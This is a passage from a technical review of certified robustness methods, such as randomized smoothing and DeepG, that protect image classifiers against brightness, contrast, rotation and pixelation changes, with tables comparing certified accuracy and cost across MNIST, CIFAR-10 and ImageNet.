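A base classifier that was not trained on randomly brightened images will get many of the copies wrong. If that leaves $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.4$, the certified shift is only 0.08. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the same problem for pixel noise, where smoothing an ordinary network tends to give poor results and the usual remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Training with random augmentation raises average accuracy over the random copies, and the formula converts that accuracy into a range of shifts within which the vote is guaranteed not to change.

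### Transformations that compose and those that don't

The argument works because adding $\delta$ and then $b$ to an image's brightness is the same as adding $\delta + b$. The random copies of an attacked image are therefore copies of the original with the shifts centred on $\delta$. Fischer and colleagues call transformations with this property composable.

Contrast and brightness together nearly have this property. Doubling the contrast and then adding 0.1 gives the same image as adding 0.05 and then doubling, so two changes always merge into one, although their parameters don't simply add. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) call this wider class of transformations resolvable and derive a separate bound for it.

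Clipping pixel values makes a brightness change irreversible, so the property no longer holds. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping, so their guarantees don't strictly cover overexposed photographs.

They also treat whole-pixel shifts as composable when a mirror image of the picture fills the gap, which is wrong if taken literally. Shifting the row $a, b, c$ one place to the right gives $a, a, b$, and shifting it back gives $a, b, b$, so $c$ is lost. Cyclic shifts are composable.

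The proof for brightness doesn't work for rotation because rotating an image involves interpolation. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice averages neighbouring pixels twice, while rotating it once by 30 degrees averages them only once. The two results look almost the same but differ slightly in most pixels, and the proof requires them to be identical.

### Bounding the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues get around this with two votes, one inside the other. Write $T_\beta$ for rotation by $\beta$ with interpolation. They look for a number $E$ such that

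$$\|T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)\|_2 \le E$$

where $\gamma$ is the attacker's angle and $\beta$ a random one. The inner vote adds random noise to the pixels, and the formula above, with $r$ now an L2 distance, guarantees that its answer can't change within a distance of $E$. This makes the interpolation error harmless. The outer vote then runs over random angles as if rotations composed exactly.

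To find $E$, the program divides the attacker's range into small intervals and tracks the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within each interval. It does this for a random sample of angles $\beta$, so the limit $E$ could fail with some small probability $\rho$. To allow for this, the program subtracts $\rho$ from $p_A$ and adds it to $p_B$.

Another difficulty is that a deployed classifier receives the rotated picture without the original. This doesn't matter for pixel changes, because if the attacked image is within $r$ of the original, the original is also within $r$ of the attacked image. For rotation, certifying the attacked image doesn't guarantee anything about the original, because rotating the picture back doesn't restore it. Fischer and colleagues therefore offer distributional and individual guarantees. The distributional guarantees estimate $E$ from other images or certify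 a test set, and assume that new images will behave similarly. For the individual guarantee, they find every original that could have produced the received picture and bound the error for all of them. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, this method certified that 81% had the same label as their originals. Its bounds are too loose for it to work well on larger images.

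For rotation, Li and colleagues keep the grid and fill in the gaps. Their smoothed classifier votes only over pixel noise. They run it on the image at angles $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ and compute the smallest L2 distance $R$ within which the vote is safe at all of them. If every angle in the attack space $S$ gives a picture closer than that to one of the tested pictures,

$$\max_{\alpha \in S}\, \min_i \|T_\alpha(x) - T_{\alpha_i}(x)\|_2 < R$$

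then the label is the same over the whole range. Suppose the vote is safe within 0.5 at 10 degrees and at the next tested angle, and no picture in between is further than 0.3 from both. No angle between them can then change the label.

The program must still bound the left-hand side over infinitely many angles. It computes the distances on a second, finer grid and adds an allowance for how much they could grow between grid points. The allowance uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle, which Li and colleagues derive from the pixel values and their distances from the centre. In one CIFAR-10 setting they used 556 angles with 200 finer points in each gap. The classifier is needed only at the 556 angles, whereas a single grid of the same fineness would require about 111,000 votes. They also blacken everything outside the largest circle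 that fits in the picture, so that no new corners appear when it is rotated.

### Deterministic verification

DeepG, published by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, computes linear lower and upper limits for every pixel over a range of angles and carries them through the layers of the network. If the lowest possible score for the right label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, the network is right at every angle in the range. This guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network itself, without any voting.

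The limits this approach computes get looser with every layer. Suppose two pixels both range from 0.2 to 0.4 as the picture turns but are always equal. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that treats them separately allows anything from -0.2 to 0.2. Linear limits that depend on the angle remove part of this slack, but enough remains that DeepG can't handle networks of the size used on ImageNet.

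### Certified accuracy and cost for rotation

| Method | Dataset | Range, either way | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | MNIST | 30° | 87.0% | 35 s |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 10.6% | up to 1,000 s |
| Fischer and colleagues | MNIST | 30° | 85% | 22 s |
| Fischer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 25% | 351 s |
| Fischer and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 30° | 50% | 100 s |
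| Fischer and colleagues | ImageNet | 30° | 6% | 100 s |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST | 50° | 97.4% | usually under 100 s |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 63.6% | usually under 200 s |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | 30° | 30.4% | about 200 to 2,000 s |

(The DeepG figures are those that Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues give. The times come from different computers.)

The 50% was certified on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into only ten classes, and the same settings certified 6% on all 1,000 classes. Finding the largest interpolation error over all the attacker's angles took too long on large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that the certificate then formally holds only against random attacks such as worst-of-10. An attacker who can search freely could in principle find an angle with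 a larger error, so the 50% isn't a true worst-case guarantee, unlike Li and colleagues' 30.4% on full ImageNet.

DeepG does much better on narrow ranges than on wide ones. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, it certified 62.5% of images, while the method of Li and colleagues certified 70.6%. Fischer and colleagues note that further refinement raises DeepG's result on MNIST to 97% but takes more time.

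Certification takes minutes because the votes are nested. For the CIFAR-10 result in the table, Fischer and colleagues used 200 random angles with 15,000 noisy copies each, or 3 million classifier runs per image. Li and colleagues save time because they stop sampling at each angle once the vote is clearly safe, and give up on the image at the first angle that fails.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

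Li and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifiers and ordinary networks of the same design. The table gives accuracy under the more damaging of two adaptive attacks. A 40% brightness range means adding or subtracting up to 0.4.

| Attack space | Dataset | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 40% | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| Brightness, 40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
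| Brightness and contrast, 40% each | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, 10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotation, 30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotation, 30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation, 30°, and brightness, 20% | CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 68.2% | 9.0% |

Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy (apart from the small statistical risk) and at most the accuracy under attack. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, it is therefore between 70.0% and 70.4% under brightness changes and between 30.4% and 37.8% under rotation.

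Certifying robustness to brightness changes lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs only slightly, from 74.4% for the ordinary network to 72.2% for the smoothed classifier. For rotation, accuracy fell to 46.2%, because the smoothed classifier takes its vote over copies with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the noise raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 55.6% but cut certified accuracy to 9.8%. On ImageNet rotations, the smoothed classifier did not perform meaningfully better under attack than the ordinary network, so the main benefit of losing 28 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs is the proof.

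The last column also gives worst-case figures for plain brightness and contrast. Shifts of up to 0.4 reduced the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy more than 30-degree rotations did. But a shift of 0.4 is large, and if the attacks left out clipping, as the certificates do, they produced pixel values outside the range of the training data. Real changes in exposure may therefore reduce accuracy less.

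Li and colleagues also tried to certify an AugMix network against a combination of slight blur, shifts, brightness and contrast. On CIFAR-10 they could certify only 0.4% of images, compared with 58.2% for their own network, although the two had similar accuracy on the most severe standard corruptions (65.6% and 67.4%). A low certified accuracy may only mean that the method can't prove anything about a network that wasn't trained for it, so this result doesn't show that an attacker could fool the AugMix network on 99.6% of images.

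### Transformations without a convenient formula

Deriving a new error bound for every transformation is laborious, and for some, such as pixelation, nobody has a suitable formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation instead. It converts the image $x$ and the parameter $\theta$ into two internal codes, adds them, and turns the sum into a picture:

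$$\tau(\theta, x) = H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big)$$

Inside the network, changing the parameter is then an addition, much like changing the brightness. What doesn't fit this pattern is a residual, which extra noise in the internal code has to cover. With $\sigma_1$ for the noise on the parameter, $\sigma_2$ for the extra noise and $D$ for the largest size of the residual, the certified range is

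$$R = \frac{1}{2M}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big), \qquad M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{D^2}{\sigma_2^2}}$$

If the residual is zero, this reduces to the brightness formula. Because the network imitates the real transformation with some error $\varepsilon$, Hao and colleagues shrink the range to $R(1 - A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ depends on the imitating network but not on the classifier. The guarantee is valid only if the limits on $D$ and $\varepsilon$ hold over a continuous range.

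On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 65.6% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, five percentage points less than Li and colleagues' specialised bound. Its accuracy under an adaptive attack was 68.4%, so the certificate was fairly tight. For pixelation, GSmooth certified 45.3% of images and its accuracy under attack was 49.2%, while the earlier methods certified no images.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) automates the derivation for resolvable transformations. At each parameter value, the program finds which of the base classifiers that would give the right label the same probability would have that probability fall fastest as the parameter changes. Adding up these worst-case rates along a path from the unaltered image gives an upper bound on the total fall. If the probability can't drop to one half before the end of the path, the whole path is certified. For brightness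 alone, this gives the familiar formula. The program estimates the rates from random samples at a grid of parameter values and interpolates between them, so some numerical error remains, but Korzh and colleagues found that it mattered little with a fine enough grid.

On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 69% of images for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 and 66% for gamma values between 0.5 and 2 (tested as two separate ranges). For brightness shifts of up to 0.2 combined with movements of up to 56 pixels in each direction, they certified 46%, compared with 2% for the method of Li and colleagues. That comparison may be unfair to the older method. In the same tests, the older method certified only 28% of images for the movements alone, while Li and colleagues had reported 50.0% for a range that includes all of those movements. Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 random copies per image, a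 hundredth of the number Li and colleagues used for such transformations. This also made certification much faster, at roughly 3 seconds per image if their published times are totals for all 500 test images. Korzh and colleagues' method doesn't cover rotation.

No certified accuracies for rotation or brightness from 2025 or 2026 were found, though some may exist. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies a related idea to radar images by voting over synthetic views of the same object, and reports its gains as accuracy under particular attacks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that certifying one input usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. That is practical for a ResNet-50 but less so for a large vision-language model, which needs far more computation per copy.
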